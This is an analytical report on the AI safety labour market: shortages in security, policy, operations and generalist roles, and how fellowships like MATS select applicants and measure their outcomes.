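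The sources disagree most clearly about information security. It appears in almost half of the postings from large AI companies, but it is not on the leaders' list of the hardest people to find, and the MATS studies hardly mention it. One likely explanation is that MATS mostly asked people in safety research about their own teams, while a company's security department recruits separately. Information security also appears in about 12% of the other postings on the board, so demand is concentrated in the large companies but exists elsewhere.

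The adverts may also exaggerate the demand. 80,000 Hours includes only jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, and it considers AI security one of its priority career paths, so a different editor might have left out many of the security jobs. The number of vacancies also doesn't show how hard they are to fill. A company that advertises 50 security posts may fill them all within a month, because there are many experienced security engineers outside AI safety.

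The job board doesn't include posts that employers fill through private searches, which are probably more common for senior staff. An employer may also advertise the same vacancy twice, or use one advert to hire several people. The analysis combines three years of postings, so it can't confirm the change between 2024 and 2025 that MATS reported.

### What do policy employers need?

Many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know how government works. Employers told MATS about candidates who couldn't say which agencies exist, what tools regulators have, or how Congress's role differs from the executive branch's. Textbooks cover some of this, but people mostly learn when to raise an issue and whom to approach by working in government. The employers therefore thought a placement in a congressional office, agency or think tank was far more useful to a trainee than a policy project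 done alone.

Policy staff also have to work with people they disagree with, often across party lines. They may spend months on a proposal and get only part of what they wanted. The employers said these social skills separated successful candidates from others who were just as good at analysis.

Employers also look for people who combine technical knowledge with policy experience. Kidd argues that tests and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour are what persuade policymakers to act, and someone has to explain what those tests do and don't prove. Research and policy were the most common pair of skills on the job board, appearing together in 414 postings, nearly half of those that needed policy skills. But "research" on the board includes legal and policy research, so it isn't clear how many of these employers wanted someone who understands how AI models work.

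The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for a person to start being useful. They counted legal work, building relationships and contributing to public consultations as experience. BlueDot expects more of a policy lead, including direct work with government and a strong network of contacts, probably because it was describing people senior enough to run a programme.

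Good candidates may be unable to take the jobs on offer. Most people who work on US policy need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy usually need to be in Brussels. Some government posts are open only to citizens, or require a security clearance or a law degree. Brussels can therefore be short of candidates while qualified Americans look for work, which may be why leaders named European citizens as hard to find. AI employers in general face similar barriers. In the UK government's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report*, firms said that visa delays, high costs and clearance requirements limited their hiring from abroad.

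There is much less public evidence about policy jobs than about technical ones. MATS left policy organisations out of its 2024 analysis because it wasn't confident it had enough data, and in 2025 it interviewed fewer people from policy organisations than from technical groups. The most thorough public account dates from 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act. Then, think tanks, nonprofits and companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda on policy or other questions, and some company teams wanted people to help put policies into practice. More recent information, most of it unpublished, suggests that employers now also want experienced political operators.

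MATS is also better placed to see technical needs than policy ones, because it has far more technical mentors. This is partly because the committee that chooses mentors has tended to rate governance researchers lower. Kidd thinks governance research is harder to do well because it is less obvious what would be useful, although he says people with a specific agenda usually have clear things to work on.

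## Why are operations and management posts hard to fill?

In 2025, leaders of AI safety organisations said that chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find. Employers also report trouble finding heads of operations, programme managers and recruiters. These posts often draw hundreds of applicants, so much of the debate about the shortage is over who counts as qualified. Some employers want people who already understand AI safety and care about it. Others think a good manager from another industry could learn what they need in a few weeks.

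### What operations staff do

A research organisation has to pay its staff on time, keep to a budget and obey the law. Operations staff set up the accounts, find a bookkeeper and an auditor, write contracts, apply for visas and train new employees. They look for an office, negotiate with the landlord and arrange cleaning and food. When they run conferences, they invite speakers, decide who can attend and cope if the venue becomes unavailable. An executive assistant answers a director's email and goes to less important meetings in the director's place.

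80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a career review first published in 2018, emphasises building systems most. If a colleague asks for access to a document, a competent assistant shares it, but an excellent one also asks why the colleague didn't already have access and changes how the organisation shares files so that nobody has to ask again.

In a group of five, the founder can do much of the operations work alongside other tasks, and everyone knows what everyone else is doing. At 10 to 20 people, a single operations manager often looks after finance, hiring and the office. By 30 or more, informal habits have usually stopped working. Managers need a common policy on pay, and new employees need written instructions because they can't simply ask the founder. The chief operating officer spends less time running events and hiring rounds and more time managing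 the people who run them.

Organisations that put this off can lose track of their own past. One person who joined a six-year-old organisation found no record of how it had made its decisions and had to piece the history together by asking one former employee after another. More groups will soon reach this stage. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) mentions an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

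### What is one operations hire worth?

Suppose an organisation has 20 researchers, and each loses 10% of the working week to expenses claims, visa forms and broken equipment. It hires one operations manager to take over these tasks, and the researchers spend the freed time on research of their usual quality. The organisation gains the work of 20 × 0.1 = 2 full-time researchers for one salary. If it had hired another researcher, that person would also have lost 10% of the week and added the work of only 0.9 full-time researchers.

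The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Gain, in full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| 20 researchers, 10% of their time freed | 2 |
| 5 researchers, 10% freed | 0.5 |
| 20 researchers, only 5% left to free | 1 |
| 20 researchers, and the runner-up for the post would have freed 8% | 0.4 |

On the first set of assumptions, an operations manager adds more than an extra researcher once a group has more than nine researchers, which helps explain why growing groups want one. The benefit of another operations hire shrinks as researchers have less other work to hand over. According to 80,000 Hours, the operations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) enabled researchers to spend more than 95% of their working time on research, so another hire there could have freed very little. Bad operations work can also waste every researcher's time. If an expenses system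 wastes two hours of each researcher's week, this organisation of 20 researchers loses 40 hours a week, which is one researcher's full working time.

The example leaves out some of the most valuable work operations staff do, such as making it possible to hire more researchers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed operations staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, said a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants.

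In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked two managers, Snyder-Beattie and Kyle Scott, to put a dollar value on operations hires, using the same question as its 2017 survey of leaders. Scott, who hired operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. Snyder-Beattie gave no single number but put an excellent hire towards the high end of the survey's range. These are two people's opinions, and 80,000 Hours called the figures "highly approximate".

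The $5 million figure for a senior hire is hard to justify by the researchers' time saved. The question covered three years, so the figure is about $1.7 million a year. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the hire would have to be worth more than eight researchers, compared with two in the worked example. That is believable if the organisation couldn't grow without that person, but not for every head of operations.

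### Do operations staff need to share the mission?

In 2018, 80,000 Hours argued that almost all operations staff should have a good "fit" with effective altruism, meaning that they should share its values, know the subjects its members discuss and care a lot about doing good. AI safety employers now ask for a similar personal commitment to the organisation's purpose, which they call mission alignment. The obvious objection is that many people run payrolls, offices and conferences well without being committed to their employer's purpose.

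80,000 Hours took advice from 12 people who had done this work, all at organisations in or close to the movement, so they knew more about committed staff than about how a good outsider might have done in the same jobs. Even so, some of them thought commitment mattered less than 80,000 Hours did.

One reason 80,000 Hours gave was turnover. It had found that employees with less interest in effective altruism were much more likely to leave and that replacing them was expensive, though it gave no figures. It also described workplaces where colleagues talk about effective altruism almost constantly, which might drive out a good accountant who would have stayed somewhere else. Employers could do something about that, but a group of eight people is in trouble if its only operations manager leaves for any reason.

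The need for staff who believe in the cause best explains the shortage where employers can't pay enough. Belief may help people put up with operations work, which tends to go unnoticed until something goes wrong and people complain, but hospital administrators put up with the same thing for a salary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, said that universities fix project managers' pay below what business offers, so someone willing to do the job well for less is very valuable. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* (2021) similarly argues that talented graduates often prefer a prestigious company to low-status work at a nonprofit. 80,000 Hours wanted employers to raise salaries, which would make it easier to hire people who don't share the mission.

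It also argued that operations staff make decisions that depend on an organisation's values. Its examples in 2018 included how much legal risk to take over visas and whether to pay for a professional accountant. An experienced outsider would probably make both decisions better than a committed beginner. The examples in its 2026 review are more convincing. A chief operating officer may have to decide which media outlets to work with, or draw up a budget that depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, which will be hard for someone who finds the organisation's forecasts absurd.

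Another reason is the way staff in these organisations talk to each other. They expect rough numerical estimates, confidence intervals and blunt feedback. Carrick Flynn, who started at the Future of Humanity Institute on a three-week contract as an office manager, argued that a team coordinates much faster when its members share priorities and ways of reasoning. That is probably true, but newcomers can learn to give a confidence interval, and there are also drawbacks to a team whose members all think alike. One person interviewed in 2026 had run informal sessions for colleagues on ordinary professional practice, such as managing people and writing down procedures. The interviewee met a lot of friction but thought the sessions could be very valuable.

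The last reason is that operations staff sometimes go on to run the organisation. Tara Mac Aulay joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, as head of operations and became its chief executive. Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in operations and now runs it. An employer who hopes to promote people this way has good reason to want someone who could lead one day. This argument is much weaker for a payroll post, and it is partly circular, because outsiders won't rise in an organisation that only trusts insiders to lead.

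Both sides agree that commitment matters less as an organisation grows. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* contrasts the first employee of a three-person start-up, who needs to believe in the product, with another recruit at Goldman Sachs. It also reports that many effective altruism organisations had successfully hired operations staff from outside the movement, partly because so few people inside it had relevant experience, such as several years working on small nonprofits' finances. GiveWell regularly hires people who are less motivated by effective altruism.

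### Hard ops and soft ops

Much of the disagreement arises because people are talking about different jobs. People in the field use "hard ops" for work that needs professional expertise, such as finance, law or human resources, and "soft ops" for work that needs knowledge of the field, such as managing a fellowship or finding researchers to hire.

The case for hiring outsiders is strong in hard ops. An accountant at a safety nonprofit needs to understand charity accounts far more than theories about misaligned AI, and someone committed to the cause but untrained in accounting could do real damage. These posts can still be hard to fill. 80,000 Hours had seen several organisations struggle to find a good bookkeeper.

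The case for hiring insiders is stronger in soft ops. A programme manager who chooses fellows has to judge which research would be useful and whose recommendation to trust. A recruiter has to notice when a candidate with an excellent CV would hate the work. Outsiders can learn these things, but the staff who could teach them are often too busy. 80,000 Hours reports that some organisations have begun to teach new staff in their first weeks, through reading groups, conferences and internal mentors.

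Many senior posts include both kinds of work. A head of operations may supervise the accounts and also help decide which research team should grow. Outsiders do get some of these jobs. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, hired a people and operations manager who had worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and the Singapore civil service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel discussion.

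Employers disagree most about research managers. One person interviewed in 2026 thought a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research. Another thought that newcomers pick up that background in weeks, and that seniority matters more. An experienced hirer of technical staff, commenting on a related post, would rather teach a technical person to manage people than teach a manager enough to set technical priorities. That preference makes sense if the manager decides which experiments to run, but less sense if the manager mainly helps researchers keep to their plans.

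Hiring managers can also mistake ignorance for lack of commitment. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* describes a highly skilled professional, new to AI safety, who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was rejected in the first round without knowing why. Shortly afterwards they went to an effective altruism conference and said, "Oh, I get it now." If a few days of conversation can clear up that much, first rounds may screen out people who needed only an introduction, although someone who understands why they were rejected may still not be ready for the job.

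### How scarce are suitable people?

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, a post from April 2026, Topaz, Covarrubias and colleagues report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. They say non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five of them meet the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence.

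The post doesn't list vacancies. Its figures come from the authors' own hiring and from anecdotes told by organisations they know but don't name. It looks mainly at roles that require more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides, so the numbers don't apply to an ordinary finance job. The size of the shortage also depends on how many of the requirements an employer insists on. If three people out of 300 meet all of them, another 30 may be competent and committed but not yet know the field, and an employer willing to train them would face a much smaller shortage.

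The post was also written by people with an interest in its conclusion. Topaz co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, and the post announced a new Kairos training programme for the people it describes as scarce. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and people who run such programmes see more applicants than almost anyone else. Most of the public evidence on this shortage comes from people who run or plan training programmes or offer career advice.

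*AI safety is maturing*, another 2026 study, is more cautious. Its two authors approached about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. By the time of writing, they had completed seven interviews, including two with the same person, and received one written answer. Both were trying to move into this kind of work and had begun with the idea of setting up a fellowship for it, a bias they discuss in the paper.

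Interviews showed that organisations felt the shortage unevenly. Someone who matches candidates to employers said that about half the roles they filled each year were close to operations. The leader of a small, established research group said hiring wasn't among their main problems, because they had recently filled their operations post through a referral. Both accounts can be true, since a well-connected employer may never notice a shortage even if capable people outside its network never hear about the job. The interviews were mostly with field-building and policy organisations, so they provide little evidence about technical groups.

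In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys of employers, its own and one by a grantmaker, in which senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. These surveys are better evidence than anecdotes, though the review also invites suitable readers to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours.

Some applicants think the problem is on the hiring side. In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026), a freelance web designer describes spending about six months trying to move into the field. The designer redesigned one organisation's events page and another's whole website without pay, took courses, went to conferences and repeatedly heard that the field needed such skills. By June this had produced some promising leads but no paid contract. The designer worried that organisations could exploit people who care about the cause and feel they have to work for nothing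 first. One commenter thought there were simply too many candidates and too little money to employ them.

The field could easily have too many web designers and too few chief operating officers. But some willing people work unpaid for months, so the hiring problem is at least partly a lack of employers who can assess them.

### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders?

Employers most want candidates with both experience and commitment, but few have both. A field-builder who reviewed the published evidence in spring 2026 and interviewed five senior operations professionals heard that most candidates are committed juniors or uncommitted seniors. She described this as anecdotal, but it fits what employers have told others.

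Suppose a group of 30 must choose between two candidates for head of operations. One is a 26-year-old who has run a university AI safety group and knows many people in the field, and the other is a 45-year-old who has taken a charity from 30 staff to 100 but has read only one book about AI. The younger candidate may design a pay scale that causes resentment for years, while the older one may design a hiring test that rejects good researchers.

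Many organisations choose a younger candidate who understands AI safety over an experienced manager who doesn't. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would give up several years of management experience for a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* leaned towards experience. They saw no shortage of motivated juniors, and thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while a junior would need years to develop professional judgement. One of them had seen a senior hire with no background in AI safety learn enough in that time and make the organisation much more efficient.

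Nobody seems to have compared how the two kinds of hire perform after a year or two. Until someone does, it would be sensible to choose the person who has the skills the organisation lacks. A founder with strong views about strategy who doesn't know how to run a payroll probably needs the 45-year-old. Several hiring managers also told 80,000 Hours that short consulting contracts are an underused way for both sides to find out whether the arrangement works.

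### The missing ladder

People in the field often use "generalist" for someone who runs projects, people or organisations and doesn't specialise in research. Generalists have no standard route into the field. A would-be researcher can move from an introductory course to a technical bootcamp, a part-time project and then a fellowship, with work to show the next employer at each stage. According to Topaz and colleagues, a generalist typically runs a university group and then hopes that a field-building organisation will hire them.

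By one estimate, seven fellowships for people outside research would train about 300 people in 2026, compared with more than 2,000 on research fellowships. The seven programmes cover journalism, communications, entrepreneurship, American and European policy, and organising university groups. None is mainly for operations, so even the figure of 300 overstates the supply of operations staff. By the same estimate, existing programmes led to only five to ten generalists a year being hired as field-builders.

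Programmes that select for research may also turn good managers into average researchers. Someone who wants a job in AI safety sees 20 research fellowships and reasonably concludes that research is the way to get one. If they later move into management, they may be using their second-best skill. Topaz and colleagues think research fellowships rarely produce generalists, but they give no figures.

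One reason operations internships are rarer than research ones is that a weak operations intern could miss a visa deadline or pay people the wrong amount, while a weak research intern wastes some of a mentor's time. Some organisations look for staff among their volunteers instead. One organiser, commenting on the April post, said they had found many of their best people by seeing which volunteers got things done, and that they now run volunteer days for that purpose.

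Research also has higher status. 80,000 Hours warns that people outside an organisation may never see what its operations staff have achieved. Someone who had worked as a researcher and a nanny before moving into operations found that colleagues expect less intelligence from people in such jobs. Among start-ups, by contrast, a common saying is that ideas are cheap and execution is everything. But status can't explain the whole shortage. One experienced safety researcher thinks leadership and strategy probably have the highest status of any work in the field, and good leaders are reportedly scarce too.

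### Field-builders, chiefs of staff and founders

Field-builders need especially detailed knowledge of AI safety, because they decide whom to train, which organisations to introduce to each other and which ideas to spread. No other industry trains people for this. Organisers of university groups are the most natural candidates, since in one week they may plan an event, recruit members and work out a strategy. But most study computer science or a similar subject and want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better.

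A chief of staff takes over work from a particular leader. Some sit in on most of the leader's meetings and manage their inbox, while others handle a whole area, such as a hiring round. One told 80,000 Hours that running an important hiring round and drafting public statements was useful mainly because it let the chief executive think about more urgent questions. The job depends on knowing what that leader would decide, which is difficult to show on a CV. This may be why leaders find good candidates so hard to identify, even though the title "chief of staff" doesn't imply any particular training.

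The evidence that founders are scarce is much weaker. Ryan Kidd of MATS has written a post called *AI safety undervalues founders*, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. A shortage is plausible because new organisations often fail, leading one brings little more reward than doing research, and people who devote their careers to reducing risk may dislike taking risks themselves.

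There seems to be no public count of how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive. At least five programmes help people to found them, and none appears to have reported a lack of promising applicants. The field may have enough potential founders and too few people willing to fund or support them. A founder with three rejections would agree, but a funder with more money than good proposals would see a shortage of founders instead.

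### The Generator Residency

Topaz and colleagues announced the Generator Residency, a programme run by Kairos and Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety organisations work. It ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026 and paid residents $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people and working out project proposals, then carried out the projects with a budget and advice from experienced generalists.

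*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes most of the projects. Two residents organised the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field, where new managers typically get no training, and began testing workshops for them. A fourth resident built a directory called Talent Commons so that organisations could share information about promising applicants who consented. Two worked as chiefs of staff. One resident invited 40 leading competitive debaters, half of them national champions, to a weekend on AI safety to try to persuade them to take up the cause.

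Most of the residents worked on finding, training or matching people. This is useful practice for a field-builder but not much like running the finances of a 40-person group, so the residency is unlikely to supply many heads of operations soon. The Lateral Workshop addressed that shortage more directly by approaching people who already had the relevant experience.

Some of the projects continued after the summer, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two of them among the programmes open to outsiders in November. They are M3, which had become a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy work in Washington. Residents also helped set up a generalist category at SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs beginners with mentors. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*,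 a follow-up from people involved in the residency, says that the field loses the most would-be generalists after they have learned about AI safety but before they have anything to show a fellowship. It recommends Mangrove, a new online platform where such people can start on projects and build credibility.

The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have a full-time one at a useful organisation within 12 months. That period ends in August 2027, and no placement figures appear to be public yet. A high placement rate would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because the residency chose people who were already likely to do well. Comparing residents with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Some residents may also end up working for the organisers, since Kairos doubled in size in six months and was recruiting for ten posts.

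Many of the experienced people employers say they want can't spend a summer in Berkeley. Ochotnicka, a would-be operations manager with a background in technology and events, objects that people with jobs, families and mortgages can't move to California for weeks, and that months of volunteering and networking are no easier for them. Other programmes are appearing in London. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, included operations and programme management in its summer 2027 fellowship there. Gen Stream is for people at an earlier stage than the Berkeley residency accepts, but it warns applicants that a cohort may not run if too few people are interested.

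## How do people enter the field, and why are so many good applicants refused?

Most people who want to do AI safety research take a series of short programmes, ending with a full-time fellowship, before they apply for jobs. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The dedicated field had the equivalent of only about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so there must be far more people training for it than it hires.

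### From an introductory course to a job

Many people begin with BlueDot, which in November 2026 was taking applications for courses on AGI strategy and frontier AI governance. Those who want to do technical work can then apply to ARENA, a bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks and takes about 30 people at a time. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals, and expects applicants to know Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability. It publishes its whole curriculum, so applicants who are turned down can study the material on their own.

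SPAR offers three months of part-time, remote research under a mentor. According to Kairos, which runs it, the autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries, working on 80 projects. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of good ones also rose.

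The full-time fellowships pay enough to live on, though some pay much more than others.

| Fellowship | Length and place | Pay | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $1,250 a week, plus housing or money for it | 5.7% (summer 2026) |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | £15,000 in total | Probably 3–10% |
| Astra | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | Probably 3–10% |
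| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About 1.6% |

Most of the lengths and pay rates come from Larkin's map of programmes, updated in November 2026. Anthropic's official page refers readers to the job description for the stipend, so the figure here is from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a repost of the terms for cohorts starting in May and July. The acceptance rates, except for MATS's, are second-hand. Larkin takes them from a roadmap posted on the forum LessWrong in May, which also gave a rate of about 20% for part-time remote programmes. Judging by SPAR's own numbers, the rate now seems nearer 10%.

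MATS has published the most about how it chooses applicants. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the 2,203 people who applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out about 200 who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest on research, technical and personal skills, and MATS used the scores to cut the pool to 804. Mentors invited 519 of these to a test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 people and put 63 on a waiting list.

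Getting in used to be much easier. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), according to Ryan Kidd of MATS in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Returning applicants did better than first-timers, though that may be because people who came close are more likely to try again.

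Some people go straight from a doctorate or an engineering job to a fellowship, and others skip fellowships altogether. In a dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships, only 12% had done another AI safety fellowship before, and 11% did another one afterwards.

The link between a fellowship and a job is clearest at Anthropic. More than 200 people have been through its fellowship programme since early 2025, and Anthropic says it has hired over 35% of fellows from past cohorts to work full-time on AI safety. By the time it hires them, it has watched them work for four months and can judge them far better than it could from an interview.

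### Do the programmes work?

MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. These are impressive figures for a 12-week programme, but they don't show how many would have entered the field anyway. MATS picks people who are already keen and able, and who may well have found another way in.

The fellows' answers suggest that many would have. When MATS asked its summer 2023 cohort what they might otherwise have done, allowing more than one answer, half said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said working at a technology company. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

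The result of that survey also depends heavily on what counts as working in the field. Of the 72 alumni who replied, 78% were working on alignment, but that includes 29% who were doing independent research, and only 49% had a job or internship. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share working on alignment could in principle be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were.

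Other programmes probably do less well than MATS. The dataset of 647 fellows also gave a figure of about 80%, but a third of them came from MATS, and the person who compiled it judged by eye who worked in AI safety. If 80% of this year's 2,000 or more fellows found lasting work in the field, it would gain at least 1,600 people, more than its entire dedicated core in 2025. At the growth rates McAleese fitted to his data, the field gains about 300 full-time equivalents a year. Some fellows take part in two programmes, and others go into universities or companies that his count misses, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

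Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave its full cost per outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining "impactful" or saying how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs claimed that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. The audit prompted ML4Good, a training programme it hadn't covered, to publish its own assessment, including a cost per outcome.

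The published estimates of counterfactual effect rely mostly on participants' opinions. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of alumni said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers may overstate the effect. A further 14% said MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six. Kairos instead had an AI agent search for past participants who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff checked each name and confirmed around 80 people. Kairos believes its programmes were mainly responsible for a large share of these careers, partly because many of these people had done no other AI safety programme.

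The cost per additional entrant depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and that information is missing. MATS's stipend and computing budget come to $39,000 per fellow over 12 weeks, excluding housing, staff and mentors' time. If 80% of fellows enter the field and none would have done so otherwise, that is about $49,000 per entrant. If 60% of fellows would have entered anyway, the programme adds only 20 people per 100 fellows, at $195,000 each. Either could be good value, since philanthropists pay more than that for a year of a senior researcher's time, but a funder would want to know which figure is closer to the truth.

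Kidd objects that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster, so it deserves credit even for those who would have arrived eventually. That is fair, but if a fellow would otherwise have entered a year later, MATS has added one year of work to the field rather than a whole career. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results.

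Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed. The programmes already have the application scores, and careers are mostly visible on LinkedIn. MATS's 63 waitlisted applicants would be an obvious comparison group for the 126 who got offers. With groups of that size, a study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in how many people enter the field, but would usually miss a difference of 10. Pooling data from several programmes would help. Some applicants who just missed will have joined another fellowship, in which case the study would measure how much better MATS is than the next option.

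An organiser at ML4Good argued that the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 put together, and that a study of borderline applicants wouldn't measure its effect on them. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, but funders could still use such a study to judge whether more places are worth paying for.

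### Why do employers turn good people away?

Many good applicants are refused mainly because there are too few people to supervise them. In the 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025, technical organisations said they lacked senior people who could mentor others. Each senior person can take on only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more.

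Suppose a research group has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, so it has room for 15 juniors. This year two juniors leave, and 300 people apply to replace them. If 30 of the applicants would do well with a good supervisor, the group has to refuse 28 people it would gladly have hired. Doubling its budget would not help, because nobody would be free to supervise the new staff. But the group could still hire someone who needs almost no supervision, which is why employers look so hard for people who can work alone.

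Organisations also turn people away for reasons other than limited supervision. A few large ones told MATS that they had room for more people but that internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Some fellowships leave places unfilled, presumably because they don't think the remaining applicants are good enough.

When supervisors are scarce, a bad hire wastes time they could have spent on someone else, so employers want strong evidence before they take anyone on. They most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. One interviewee dismissed academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety researcher who has mentored 20 people can say that a candidate is the second best of them, and an employer who knows that researcher can judge how good the candidate is likely to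 be.

Applicants from outside the field have nobody to write such a reference. A fellowship can provide one, but fellowships ask for references too, and MATS asks for two. In MATS (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. But they were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of the fellows, and added little once the analyst accounted for the rest of the application. Relying on references may therefore partly favour people who already know someone in the field.

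Even the people who run selection processes can't predict performance well. In three MATS cohorts, everything in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well they then did. The comparisons with performance cover only people who were admitted, so the test may still be useful for screening out applicants who can't program. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early impressions of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

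With assessments this noisy, a programme that takes one applicant in 18 will refuse many who are as good as those it accepts.

### What applicants go through

In 2019, a German medical graduate wrote *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym. The graduate had ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions, mostly in research, operations and grantmaking at effective altruist organisations, and received no offers. They withdrew three of the applications, and one employer hired no one.

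The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The longest, for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. Only four of the 20 processes included any pay for this time. The author felt they were being told, "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you."

One person who replied had done much better, winning a place on the same Future of Humanity Institute programme. They had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and had previously worked at an effective altruist organisation. Two cases prove little, but this is what one would expect if experience inside the movement counts for a lot.

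The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later released data on 12 posts it had advertised between January 2021 and April 2022. The seven it was actively trying to fill drew an average of 54 applications each, and about 1.9% of applicants were hired. CEA had first reported 2.4%, but that figure left out a post for which it hired nobody. The other five posts were open invitations to express interest, and none led directly to a hire.

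CEA concluded that it was at most slightly more selective than technology companies. It had hired one of 52 applicants for a product manager's post, while companies using the recruitment software Ashby hired about 4% of applicants for similar jobs. A commenter pointed out that those companies made offers to 8% or 9% of applicants and half the candidates declined, whereas everyone CEA chose accepted. Measured by offers, CEA was more than four times as selective. A CEA employee replied that when it advertised another product manager's post more widely, it received 113 applications, although its standards hadn't changed. Acceptance rates can therefore be misleading, because heavy advertising lowers them even if the number of suitable applicants stays the same.

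Those data are old and come from an organisation that doesn't specialise in AI safety. A more recent set of 25 interviews, from 2026, included 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety after an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government and technology. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another spent weeks on applications and work tests, then found that the final interviewer hadn't seen the earlier work. Seven could no longer justify the effort.

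The interviewers also spoke to seven people who hire or match candidates. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately qualified. Others had met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs, which AI tools had apparently tailored to the advert. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Many of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems in hiring, so people with a grievance are probably over-represented.

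Applying for fellowships also takes a lot of time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. If the 804 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 had each spent that long, the total would be about 17,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work.

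### Is it misleading to advertise a shortage?

In February 2026 these frustrations led to a long argument on the effective altruism forum. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked how the field could be short of people when every post on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. He also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were so urgent and money was available. He suspected that most people would end up donating or volunteering instead, and thought advisers should tell them so.

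Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two explanations. Applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills or deep knowledge of the field that a job requires. And a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it don't have enough managers to take them on. He added that jobs at effective altruist organisations are very competitive, but there are many useful jobs elsewhere.

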